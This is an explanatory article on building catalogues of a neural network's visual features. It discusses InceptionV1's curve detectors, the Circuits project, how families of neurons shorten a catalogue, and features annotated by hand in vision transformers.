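# Cataloguing the visual features of a neural network: what full coverage requires and when it is worth the effort

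## Neurons, features and the aim of a complete catalogue

A catalogue of a neural network's visual features lists the network's internal parts and describes what in an image makes each one respond. It can cover the whole network or a stated portion, such as the first few layers. The reasons for making one are the usual reasons for looking inside a network. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on tools for inspecting image networks, names confidence about behaviour in the real world, the detection of bias, and scientific curiosity. Researchers have described a handful of parts in great detail, but describing all of them is a different kind of task, since even a modest network from 2014 has thousands.

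### How an image network computes

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Much of the early work on cataloguing concerns one classifier, InceptionV1, which *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced as GoogLeNet. It has 22 layers with adjustable weights and scores 1,000 categories, with separate categories for Siberian husky and Eskimo dog.

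Each layer turns the numbers it receives from the layer before into a new set of numbers. In a convolutional network such as InceptionV1, a layer does this with filters, which are small grids of weights learned in training. Stanford's course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* give the example of a first-layer filter that covers 5 × 5 pixels in three colours and so has 75 weights. To apply the filter to a patch of the picture, the computer multiplies each of the patch's 75 pixel values by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. Most networks then replace a negative result with zero. The result is the filter's activation at that position, max(0, *w* · *p* + *b*), where *w* is the weights, *p* the patch and *b* the bias. A high activation means that the patch closely matches the pattern in the weights.

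The filter then slides across the picture and repeats the sum at every position, which produces a map of activations. In *Image Classification with CNNs*, lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), a 5 × 5 filter on a 32 × 32 picture gives a 28 × 28 map, and six filters give six maps. Each filter in the next layer spans all six maps, so it can respond to combinations of features that the earlier filters detected. After training, first-layer filters mostly detect oriented edges and opposing colours, while filters several layers later respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

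The map of activations that one filter produces is called a channel, and researchers who study these networks usually count each channel as one neuron. According to the Stanford notes, the first layer of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, has 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 neurons if every position counts separately, but only 96 sets of weights. A detector of horizontal edges is as useful in one corner of a picture as in another, so the designers of convolutional networks make all positions share a filter. Describing the same filter again for each of the 3,025 positions would add nothing. Based on the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list, InceptionV1 has about 2.8 million activations per picture in the main layers, and about 5,800 channels.

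### Two ways of looking at a unit

The simplest way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run many pictures through the network, record the neuron's activation on each, and look at those that score highest. Researchers call these pictures dataset examples. Because they are real images, they show how the neuron responds to ordinary images. A careful investigator also samples from the rest of the activation range, to see what excites the neuron moderately or hardly at all. But things in photographs occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one the neuron responds to. If the top pictures all show dogs on lawns, the neuron might be responding to the dogs, the grass or the collars.

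Feature visualisation provides evidence that dataset examples cannot about what causes a neuron to respond. The method in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, and adjusts all the pixels to raise it. It then repeats these steps, 2,560 times for most images in the article. Whatever appears in the finished image is there because it made the neuron respond more strongly.

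Without constraints, however, the procedure produces an image full of fine-grained noise that excites the network but resembles nothing in a photograph. Researchers therefore add constraints. They may shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Or they may penalise fine detail, although this suppresses genuine edges along with the noise. Stronger constraints give more natural pictures but make it harder to tell what came from the neuron and what came from the constraint.

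An accurate synthesised image can also mislead by showing only one of the things that excite a neuron. The 2017 article gives the example of neuron 143 in mixed4a, a middle layer of InceptionV1. The first visualisation contained eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images together and rewarded them for differing from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and they mostly shared the texture of fur. Dataset examples broadly confirmed the revised guess that the neuron detected fur, and the two methods together were more convincing than either would have been alone. One of the dataset examples was a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat.

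Both tools run without much human help. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published images for every channel of InceptionV1 as an appendix in 2017, so a complete set of images already exists. It lacks written descriptions, and to produce them a person or program still has to look at each image, guess what the channel detects and check that guess.

### Features, and neurons that mix them

A feature is a property of images that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. In the convenient case, one neuron corresponds to one feature, but a network can also represent a feature by a combination of neurons. The layer mixed4a has 512 channels, so its activations at one position form a list of 512 numbers, or a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space gives each neuron a weight, and a single neuron is the special case in which all the other weights are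 zero. A "unit" is any neuron or direction that a catalogue lists as a separate item.

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are harder to catalogue. Neuron 55 of the layer mixed4e in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, checked whether these share some subtle property and concluded that they do not, because the visualisations clearly show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. A neuron that responds to both left-facing and right-facing dog heads is not polysemantic in this sense, because both are views of one thing. Polysemantic neurons need longer entries, but they are a bigger problem for explaining how neurons connect. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations that nobody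 can examine separately.

The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. This is possible because a 512-dimensional space has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly so. *Zoom In* describes what looks like an example. A neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars, and in the next layer the car signal is spread across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This lets the network use one fewer neuron, and later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear in the same image.

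A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network trained to undo this kind of mixing. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and a catalogue can then list the directions in that set instead of neurons.

Researchers disagree about how far this undermines a catalogue of neurons. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) points to layers with thousands of dimensions, concepts that many neurons represent jointly, and polysemantic neurons. The people who proposed the first large catalogue knew of these difficulties but still thought neurons were a reasonable place to start.

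### The Circuits project

The Circuits project began in March 2020 as a series of short articles in the online journal Distill, most of them by researchers at OpenAI. The plan was to go through the neurons of InceptionV1 one by one and try to understand each neuron and its connections. The project estimated that the network has around 10,000 neurons, which is a lot but manageable for a group of people working together. The organisers invited outsiders to take part, with small tasks for newcomers, and expected the results to appear as brief papers on single circuits or small families of features.

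Even the length of the list depends on a decision about what to count, as the figure of 10,000 shows. The main layers in the table of Szegedy and colleagues have about 5,800 channels, including 1,056 in the first five layers. Narrow layers inside the network's modules, which compress the signal before a larger filter runs over it, add nearly 1,500. The 1,000 category scores bring the total to about 8,300. The project's figure is therefore either a generous rounding or includes other parts, such as the auxiliary classifiers that the designers attached to the middle of the network for training.

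*Zoom In*, the essay that opened the series, rests the project on three claims that Olah and colleagues describe as deliberately speculative. The claim about features is that they are the basic units of neural networks, correspond to directions, and can be rigorously studied and understood. In support, Olah and colleagues cite thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, after which they believed that the typical neuron, or in some cases some other direction, is understandable. They also acknowledge a sceptical literature, which argues that networks respond mainly to texture and local patterns and that apparently meaningful neurons have been misread. Their experience is some evidence for the claim, but they were looking for meaning, and they did not measure a success rate.

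The claim about circuits is that the weights between features form small networks, or circuits, that people can also understand. In a simple example, the car detector in mixed4c has weights that favour wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. Circuits of this size make the approach testable, because anyone who understands one should be able to predict the effect of editing a weight.

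The remaining claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks, and it has the least support. The researchers had found curve detectors, and detectors of a boundary between coarse and fine patterns, in four networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), but they called this evidence anecdotal. If universality holds in a strong form, a single "periodic table of visual features" could be used for many networks. If it mostly fails, each important network needs its own catalogue, and the work starts again whenever a new model replaces the old one. All four networks are convolutional, and Li and colleagues tell their students that transformers, a different design, have since taken over in computer vision. The evidence from these four networks does not show how much of a catalogue would carry over to a transformer.

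### What it means to understand every neuron

"Understanding every neuron" can mean naming each one, giving a tested account of what it responds to, or explaining how the network computes and uses it. People often confuse these, though they require very different amounts of work.

Someone names a feature, for example "floppy ear", after looking briefly at a visualisation and a page of dataset examples. Names help people navigate a catalogue, but they leave out a lot of detail. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears and in what surrounds them. A list of names would give them all the same label. Some visual patterns have no convenient name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun strikes rippling water.

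A tested account of a neuron's responses describes what excites the neuron and what does not, and has survived some attempt to disprove it. *Zoom In* presents seven lines of evidence for InceptionV1's curve detectors as a general toolkit. Four of them concern responses: feature visualisation, dataset examples, artificial test images, and rotated pictures, used to check whether one detector stopped firing as its neighbour started. Even together, these tests could miss a rare second trigger that no one thought to try, so an honest entry also records its limits.

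An account of how the network computes and uses the neuron draws on the other three lines of evidence. The researcher reads from the weights which earlier features excite or inhibit the neuron, checks that later neurons use its output in a way that fits the description, and sets a fresh group of weights by hand to see whether the imitation behaves like the original. This can reveal things that the other accounts miss. For example, "car detector" is a fair name for the neuron in mixed4c, and a thorough test of its responses might well confirm it, but the researcher has to follow the connections forward to discover that the neuron's signal ends up among dog detectors.

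Explaining a neuron from its weights can take less work than testing it with artificial images. Olah and colleagues found this for abstract features, such as a dog's head in any pose, where the test images take a lot of effort but the weights stay fairly easy to read. But reading the weights depends on already knowing what the neighbouring neurons do. There are also many more things to look at, since two adjacent layers of 512 channels each have 262,144 pairs of neurons between them, even if most of the weights are small.

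A cataloguer thus has to trade depth, the amount of evidence gathered on each unit, against breadth, the share of units studied at all. Suppose one person has 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to catalogue a network of 10,000 neurons. Giving every neuron equal time allows twelve minutes each, enough for a name and perhaps a quick check. Giving forty hours to each neuron studied produces fifty well-founded entries and leaves 99.5 per cent of the network unstudied. Intermediate plans are possible, and some neurons come in families that detect variants of one feature. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) count ten rotated copies of the curve detector, and someone who has studied one of them closely can catalogue the other nine much faster. The best way to divide the hours depends on what the catalogue is for and on how much another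 hour on a familiar neuron would add compared with a first hour on an unstudied one.

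## What one thorough entry takes: the curve detectors of InceptionV1

Members of the Circuits project studied ten neurons in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1, in unusual depth. Each responds to curves at a particular orientation. The researchers understood the basics at first glance and expected the work to take a week, but it took months. Their study shows what the extra time can add to a catalogue entry.

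The researchers chose curves because these neurons fall between first-layer neurons, which almost everyone accepts detect edges, and later neurons, which many doubt really detect ears or cars. A curve is only slightly more complex than an edge and is easy to draw. The neurons are also close enough to the pixels for a researcher to trace every connection back to the input. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues report that the neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and slightly more strongly when the two sides of the curve differ in colour.

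### What "curve detector" claims

When one of these neurons fires strongly, the image reliably contains a curve. That is easy to show, but people who call a neuron a curve detector usually mean more, and the researchers separated four further claims. Causality means the curve itself makes the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to appear alongside curves. Generality means the neuron responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. Purity means it has no second, unrelated function. The family claim is that the ten neurons together cover all orientations.

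Feature visualisation gives the first evidence for causality. Every image that the researchers synthesised to excite these neurons contained curves, even when they rewarded the images for differing from one another. This also supports purity, since a neuron that responded about equally to curves and to something else should have yielded images of both. But a synthesised image shows only what excites a neuron most, and a neuron that fires strongly for curves could fire weakly for something different. To test for this, the researchers used photographs. Some of the work had to be done by hand, so they concentrated on one neuron, number 379 in mixed3b (3b:379).

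### How 3b:379 responds to photographs

3b:379 fires on 11 per cent of patches from the ImageNet photographs, where each patch is as large as the area the neuron covers. On the other 89 per cent, its weighted sum is negative and so becomes zero. The average sum is about −200, so the neuron is usually well short of firing. Above zero, stronger activations are exponentially rarer.

In patches sampled from the whole range, the strongest activations come from curves that resemble the feature visualisation. Weak activations come from imperfect curves, which may be too flat or slightly off the preferred orientation. Sums near zero mostly come from straight lines and patches with no arc, and the most negative sums come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

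One of the researchers then divided the neuron's full range of activations into bins 100 units wide and drew the same number of images at random from each. He labelled the images, more than 800 in total, by hand without seeing their activations, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing a different way, and images without a curve. The labels matched the activations well, and strong activations came almost entirely from images labelled as curves.

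Equal sampling ensures that rare, strong activations appear among the labelled images, but it hides how rare they are. When the researchers weighted each bin by its true frequency, the strong activations nearly disappeared from the chart. The neuron, 3b:379, now seemed to respond weakly or not at all to most of the images classed as curves, which made it look like a poor curve detector.

The researchers weighted each activation level by its contribution to expected value instead of its frequency, arguing that a neuron affects the rest of the network through the size of its output. If *p*(*a*) is the probability density of activation *a*, the neuron's expected activation is the integral of *a* · *p*(*a*) over all activations. Each level contributes *a* · *p*(*a*), which is zero when the neuron does not fire. The share due to curves is the sum of these contributions, each multiplied by the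 fraction of images at that level that are curves, divided by the expected activation.

The table shows the calculation for an invented neuron that, like 3b:379, fires in 11 per cent of cases.

| Activation | Cases | Cases that are curves | Total activation | Activation from curves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8,900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 100 | 90 | 54 | 9,000 | 5,400 |
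| 600 | 10 | 10 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 114 | 25,000 | 11,900 |

Curves account for 114 of the 1,100 cases in which this neuron fires, or about 10 per cent, but for 11,900 of its 25,000 units of activation, or 48 per cent. The example also shows why the researchers did not report recall, the share of all curves to which the neuron responds. If the labeller had wrongly marked 1 per cent of the silent cases as curves, the neuron would appear to miss 89 curves, and its measured recall would fall from 100 per cent to 56 per cent.

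For the real neuron, curves and imperfect curves contribute 55 per cent of expected activation. The researchers considered this figure conservative because some later layers keep only the highest activation in each neighbourhood, which gives strong responses even more influence than the formula does.

That leaves 45 per cent from images that the labeller did not class as curves of the right orientation. The researchers attribute this to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. This explanation has some support, because after hours of looking at curves the labeller was seeing after-images and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. But we cannot tell from one labeller's judgements of one neuron how much of the 45 per cent is error, and this is the largest gap in the evidence for purity.

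### Tracing a response to the layer before

Many of the patches that excite 3b:379 most are pictures of clocks. Attribution, which divides a neuron's response among the things that produced it, can determine whether the neuron detects clocks.

Before the network replaces negative values with zero, the neuron's response is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, mixed3a, plus a bias *b*. If *h*ᵢ is the activation of one of those earlier neurons at one position and *w*ᵢ is its weight, the response is *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ, and each product *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ is one neuron's contribution on that image. The researchers ran feature visualisation on all the contributions together to produce a picture of what the earlier neurons had detected and passed on. They used absolute values so that the picture would also include whatever had inhibited the neuron.

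For the clocks, attribution points to the curved rim. It also reveals faint curves in many of the images that the labeller had put in another group, which supports the idea that part of the 45 per cent is labelling error. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the picture can show only what neurons in mixed3a detect, and those that feed 3b:379 mainly detect lines and smaller curves. The sum is also slightly idealised. The curve neurons receive their input through one of InceptionV1's narrow compressing layers, and as Olah and colleagues acknowledge, multiplying the two sets of weights together ignores a step between them that sets negative values to zero.

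### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

A tuning curve shows how a neuron's response changes as one property of the image changes. Neuroscientists have long used them to study the visual system. The researchers took photographs that excited one of the ten neurons, rotated them step by step, and recorded all ten responses. Each neuron's response formed a smooth bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, the next started. This is the main evidence that the ten neurons are a family that detects rotated versions of the same curve.

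The detectors cover the full circle less evenly than the claim suggests, with two large gaps between neighbouring orientations and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to curves in two directions partly fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more detectors in the gaps that a study of single neurons had missed.

Photographs are not labelled with the radius of every curve in them, so the researchers also generated images of curves at many orientations and radii and recorded how strongly each one excited the neurons. The most effective images raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the neurons' average on photographs. This is strong evidence for causality, because a plain drawn curve contains no other object, such as a clock or wheel, that could be the real cause. Changing the curve's colour or filling it in made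 little difference, which supports generality.

The researchers also used drawings to test shapes that resemble curves. The neurons respond partially to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. This makes sense if a straight edge is a curve of infinite radius, but the neurons might also respond to any shape pointing the right way. To check, the researchers drew sharp angles and rounded them off in stages. A neuron responded when one side of a sharp angle lined up with its preferred curve, and the response grew as the corner became rounder.

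The drawings also showed that, in places, a change in orientation or radius that a person could barely see shifted the response by several standard deviations. The description "responds to curves at this orientation" therefore summarises average behaviour well but does not reliably predict the response to any one image.

For reasons that remain unexplained, the neurons respond more strongly when short lines stick out at right angles from the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers suggest several explanations, including the spokes of wheels, the markings on clock faces, a role in detecting fur, and a side effect of how the network builds the detectors, but they don't favour any of them.

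### How the network builds a curve detector

These experiments all concern what the neurons respond to. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied how the network computes the response and tested their answer by building a copy.

The computation starts with Gabor filters, which are edge detectors made of parallel bands of positive and negative weights. The next layers combine these into rough line detectors, then into detectors of longer lines and small curves. The neurons in mixed3b combine these into detectors of larger curves. Every stage works in much the same way, because a short piece of a curve is almost straight, or at least resembles a smaller curve touching it at that point.

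The weights show this directly. Olah and colleagues describe the 5 × 5 grid of weights that connects an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights form the shape of the curve, so the later neuron responds when small curves line up along the path of a large one. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. This inhibition may explain why the later detectors do not respond to curves facing the opposite way, although the early ones respond to them weakly.

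The grids of weights rotate along with the neurons. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues call this equivariance, meaning that rotating the image has the same effect as shifting the responses along the list of ten neurons. The formula is *f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*), where *x* is the image, *f*(*x*) the ten responses and *g* a rotation. This holds only approximately, and the four neurons in their illustration were chosen for their clean weights. Still, an entry has much less to explain, because the 100 connections between two evenly spaced families of ten fall into just ten kinds if only the difference in orientation matters.

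To find this structure, the researchers sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families and drew a diagram of how the families connect. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, the philosopher Rabiza (2024) compares the procedure to how biologists explain a mechanism, by taking it apart, working out what each part does, and putting it back together. To put the mechanism back together, the researchers started with a blank network and set its weights by hand, following their account of the algorithm rather than copying the trained weights. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes the result as a reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a small Python program filling in the weights. The program generated around 50,000 weights, and its short length is evidence that the explanation is much simpler than the weights it explains.

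When Cammarata and colleagues showed both networks the same drawn curves, the hand-written neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of links between neuroscience and AI, likewise treats the copy as recovering the main findings from the trained network. But the copy is worse at handling colour and texture, which suggests that it captures the geometry of curve detection and omits much of what makes the trained neurons work on photographs. The copy shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but not that the trained neurons do nothing else. Those neurons also have many small weights whose role nobody has worked out.

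*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a similar circuit in a vision transformer. It traces a detector of upper-half curves back through simpler curves and lines to colour contrasts, a sequence it finds strikingly similar to InceptionV1's. The units are learned features rather than neurons, and this is a single circuit, but the similarity suggests that this part of a catalogue might carry over to a very different network.

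### Why later layers are harder

Curve detectors are close to the best case for a thorough entry, partly because the researchers chose them for being easy to study. Only a few layers separate them from the pixels. A short program can draw the relevant images and vary their orientation and radius. The ten neurons also form a regular family, so each experiment or explanation works for all of them.

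These advantages begin to disappear in the next layer. Neuron 406 in mixed4a looks like a detector of upward-facing curves that also responds, for no obvious reason, at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, and the researchers decided that "tilted circle in three dimensions" described it better. Testing the neuron only with drawn curves would have produced a precise tuning curve for the wrong property.

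Another layer on, neuron 409 in mixed4b responds to dogs' heads. Olah asks how anyone would know that it does not just detect snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Feature visualisation helps, since the synthesised image combines snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head. But no short program can draw every dog's head. A researcher could vary the viewing angle with a three-dimensional model, as Olah and colleagues suggest, but breed, fur, lighting and expression would still vary in ways that no small set of scales captures. There is therefore no real equivalent here of the complete map of responses to orientation and radius.

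A single tuning curve for a whole family is mostly unavailable too. Olah and colleagues find that rotated copies become less common in the middle layers, where mirrored pairs, such as left-facing and right-facing snouts, are more common. Explaining one member of a pair saves the work on only one other neuron, compared with nine others for the curve detectors. A hand-written copy is even harder to make, because it would also need hand-written versions of the eye, snout and fur detectors, and the copied curve detectors already fell short on texture.

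Other methods work at any depth. A researcher can sample images from the whole range of activations, label them without seeing the activations, and calculate how much of the expected activation a description covers. Attribution and reading the weights also work if someone has already described the neurons in the previous layer. Researchers can also edit the network, which doesn't require drawing test images. In one test that Olah reports, removing a detector of right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. This shows that the network depends on the neuron as its description implies.

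### What an entry can contain

The curve study suggests six grades of catalogue entry, each adding to the one before. An entry at any grade should state what nobody has checked.

1. A label, such as "curve detector", written after a brief look at the unit. A reader has no way to judge whether it is right.

2. The label together with several varied feature visualisations and the strongest dataset examples. A reader can now check the label against the pictures.

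3. A profile of responses across the whole range, including how often the unit fires and what share of its expected activation the description covers. For 3b:379 these figures are 11 and 55 per cent. This is the lowest grade at which an entry can say how much of a unit's behaviour remains unexplained.

4. Controlled tests with drawn or altered images. They should include near misses, such as angles for a curve detector, and the responses of any related units to the same images.

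5. An account of the unit's connections, which says which earlier units excite or inhibit it and which later units use its output.

6. A mechanism that has passed a test. The researcher predicts what an edit to the weights will do and then makes the edit, or builds a copy from the explanation and compares the two. The curve detectors reached this grade, and their response to comb-like lines is still unexplained.

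## Two catalogues made by hand

The ten curve detectors took months to study, and the first five layers of InceptionV1 contain 1,056 neurons. Members of the Circuits project set out to cover them all, writing whole articles about a few neurons and spending only a few minutes on many others. In 2020 they published the result as an illustrated guide that sorts the neurons into families of similar detectors. In 2025, other researchers hand-annotated about 6,600 learned features from every layer they studied in three vision transformers. Both groups covered this many by skipping most of the tests used on the curve detectors.

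### The first five layers of InceptionV1

The guide grew out of Olah's plan to spend at least a little time on every neuron in the network. The early layers were a natural place to start because they are small and close to the pixels. The team classified each neuron using feature visualisations, dataset examples, the weights from the previous layer and how the next layer uses it. Readers can click on any neuron to see the 50 neurons in each neighbouring layer that it connects to most strongly, so they can check whether the team illustrated only the tidiest circuits.

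The team suspected that some families were real groups, but it had little confidence in others or had created them for convenience. It mainly wanted the families to help researchers find their way around. It cited biology as a precedent, where naturalists classified species long before the theory of evolution explained why the groups existed.

The first layer, conv2d0, has 64 neurons. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a blog post about the guide, 85 per cent of them fall into two categories, line detectors and detectors of contrasting colours. The line detectors are the Gabor filters that the curve detectors start from. A Gabor filter responds only when the light and dark sides of an edge line up with its bands, so it misses the same edge if light and dark are swapped. Most have a partner with every weight reversed, which responds to some of the edges the first filter misses.

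In conv2d1, "complex Gabor" neurons combine these partners with other filters of similar orientation. Each one therefore fires for an edge at its preferred angle, almost regardless of the edge's exact position or which side is darker. The weights are easy to read because filters in this layer cover only one position, so each connection is a single number.

About a quarter of the neurons in conv2d2 are line detectors, which prefer one long line to the repeated bands that Gabor filters prefer. Olah and colleagues found that a change of colour across the line excites these neurons, while a change of colour along the line inhibits them. They also fire moderately for some shapes that are not quite lines, such as a small curve that touches the preferred line, so even the simple name "line detector" is approximate.

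In mixed3a, the black-and-white detectors have large weights from colour detectors, almost all of them negative. Such a neuron computes roughly NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …), so any strong colour silences it. This formula describes the neuron more exactly than grey pictures could.

The weights of the boundary detectors in mixed3b show that these neurons combine several cues that one object ends and another begins, including a change of colour or from fine to coarse pattern. They respond in much the same way whichever side has which colour or pattern. In feature visualisations and dataset examples, they look like more edge or curve detectors, which is why it helps to look at the weights as well.

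### What the guide could not sort

Mixed3b was also the hardest layer for the team to catalogue. Some of its 480 neurons respond to simple things, such as one colour surrounded by another, while others respond to crude heads. Others seem partway to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things. These are too complex to describe as lines and colours but not specific enough to name after an object. An automatic labelling method also gives some neurons in this layer labels that contradict the team's own.

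In a 2020 talk, Olah estimated coverage of early vision at about 80 per cent, which would leave roughly 210 of the 1,056 neurons without a satisfactory account. He also said that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 neurons quite well. If about 850 of those are in the first five layers, the team understood only about 24 per cent of the neurons in later layers. The researchers based these figures on their own judgement, without an outside test.

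Some of the neurons that the team could not place in any family turn out to be mixtures. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used a sparse autoencoder to divide one of them, neuron 44 of conv2d1, into detectors of brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrasts and complex Gabor patterns. The same method split a mixed3b neuron that prefers boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. These are selected examples, so we can't infer from them how many of the roughly 210 difficult neurons would divide as neatly.

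### 6,600 features in three vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into small square patches and carries a list of numbers for each patch from layer to layer. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* covers three of these networks. One learned to classify ImageNet photographs, another (CLIP) learned to match pictures with captions, and the third (DINOv2) learned from pictures alone. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on each layer and annotated 6,600 of the resulting features, 200 per layer, which implies 33 layers, or 11 in each network.

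Annotators saw the pictures and patches that activated a feature most strongly, along with the pictures' categories. They needed the patches because a feature in an early layer may respond to a single patch, and the whole picture then gives little clue to what the feature detected. The researchers did not use synthesised images, which they considered less informative for transformers. Each entry in this catalogue is therefore a label with supporting pictures, and gives little information about what activates the feature weakly.

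The researchers also tested whether learned features were easier to interpret than the networks' raw neurons. For each layer, they drew 640 displays at random from a mixture of features and neurons, and rated each one without knowing which it showed. A display scored 1 if the rater could interpret it, 0.5 for "maybe" and 0 if not, and the rater added a brief explanation. Sixteen students with no special knowledge of the field then followed the same procedure for about two hours each, in case experience had biased the researchers' ratings.

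Both groups gave features higher scores than neurons in every layer. Scores were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones, where some features responded to things that are hard to recognise, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a perspective view. The blinding makes it unlikely that raters favoured the method they expected to win. But a high score means only that a rater saw a pattern in the strongest examples. Nobody used the explanations to predict how a feature would respond to new pictures, so the comparison shows that features look more coherent than neurons, but not how accurate their descriptions are.

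For the full catalogue, the researchers sorted the features into eleven categories and checked one another's interpretations. Eight of the categories describe content: line, shape, colour, texture, object, background, position, and a "semantic" category for consistent ideas that may not fit a single word. The other three are miscellaneous, polysemantic and uninterpretable. Categories for failures are useful because they show how much of a layer could not be described. But the categories are much broader than InceptionV1's families. "Line", for instance, can include both curve detectors and straight-line detectors.

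In all three networks, features progress from colours and lines in early layers to objects in later ones, much as they do in convolutional networks. Some early features depend on how the transformer divides the image into patches. One first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners but does not respond when a corner is split between patches. A feature five layers later responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal.

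The transformers also contain position detectors, which respond to a particular row, column or patch whatever the picture shows. The researchers found them automatically, by measuring how much a feature's firing depends on position:

*I* = (1/*T*) Σₚ [*f*ₚ log(*f*ₚ/*f*) + (1 − *f*ₚ) log((1 − *f*ₚ)/(1 − *f*))]

Here *T* is the number of patches, *f*ₚ is how often the feature fires at position *p*, and *f* is how often it fires overall. If the feature fires equally often everywhere, every term is zero. The researchers counted any feature that scored above 0.05 as a position detector, and together these features covered the whole picture.

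The study covers every layer, but only a sample of the features in each. In one late layer it discusses features with numbers as high as 2,729 or more, so 200 features would be at most about 7 per cent of that layer's list. If 30 per cent of the layer's features detected objects, a random sample of 200 would usually give an estimate within about six percentage points of that share. But the sample would have at most about a 7 per cent chance of including any particular feature a reader wanted to look up. The InceptionV1 guide is better for looking up particular neurons, because it has a place for every neuron in five layers, but it doesn't show what share of the later layers would fit its families.

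### How families shorten a catalogue

When neurons form a family, as the curve detectors do, a cataloguer can describe the feature once and then list how each neuron differs. Olah and colleagues compare this to reading a computer program and realising that the same function appears many times.

Members of a family can differ in more than rotation. Circle detectors vary in scale, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers, so one family can span several layers. Neurons that detect one colour surrounded by its opposite vary in hue, and they appear as late as the seventh or eighth layer.

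A cataloguer also has to know when two sets of parameters describe the same neuron. A line rotated by 180 degrees is the same line, so line detectors need only half the orientations that curve detectors need. Colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, vary in both hue and orientation. Rotating one by 180 degrees has the same effect as swapping its two hues, so eight hues and eight orientations give 64 combinations but only 32 different detectors. A single description with two parameters covers all of them.

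The connections between families follow a similar rule. If *T* is a transformation such as a rotation, the weight from neuron *a* to neuron *b* approximately equals the weight from *T*(*a*) to *T*(*b*). Convolutional networks are built to follow this rule exactly for shifts across the picture. InceptionV1 also learned to follow it approximately for rotation and colour, without being designed to.

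To estimate how much work grouping neurons into families might save, suppose a cataloguer has 1,000 neurons to describe, roughly as many as the InceptionV1 guide covers. Suppose also that a full description takes two hours, and that adding a neuron to a family already described takes six minutes, enough to record its parameters and try one test image.

| Grouping | Full descriptions | Hours |
|---|---:|---:|
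| No families | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 80% of neurons in mirrored pairs | 600 | 1,280 |
| 80% in families of ten | 280 | 640 |
| 80% in families of twenty | 240 | 560 |
| 90% in families of ten | 190 | 470 |

With families of ten, the catalogue needs 80 descriptions for the families, 200 for the neurons outside them, and 800 short checks. More than two-thirds of the descriptions go to the fifth of neurons outside families. Doubling the size of the families saves only 80 hours, while halving the number of neurons left over saves 170. Mirrored pairs save much less time, so the middle layers, where they are common, are likely to take more time per neuron.

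The table leaves out the time needed to find the families. Olah and colleagues warn that finding them can take a lot of poring over individual neurons, though a computer might do some of this work. Tripp, Wong and Taylor (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, describe an automatic search for the image properties that account for most of the variation in a group of neurons' responses. The search found the correct properties when they tested it on an artificial set of Gabor filters, where they already knew the answer. They also report success with the first two layers of InceptionV1, but those layers contain only 128 of the guide's 1,056 neurons and have the simplest families.

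### Real groups or convenient ones?

Anyone who sorts a thousand pictures will end up with groups, so researchers need evidence that was not used in the sorting to show that a group also exists in the network. InceptionV1 provides some because most of its layers divide into four branches, which work separately and then combine their results. If the groups were arbitrary, their members should be scattered across the branches.

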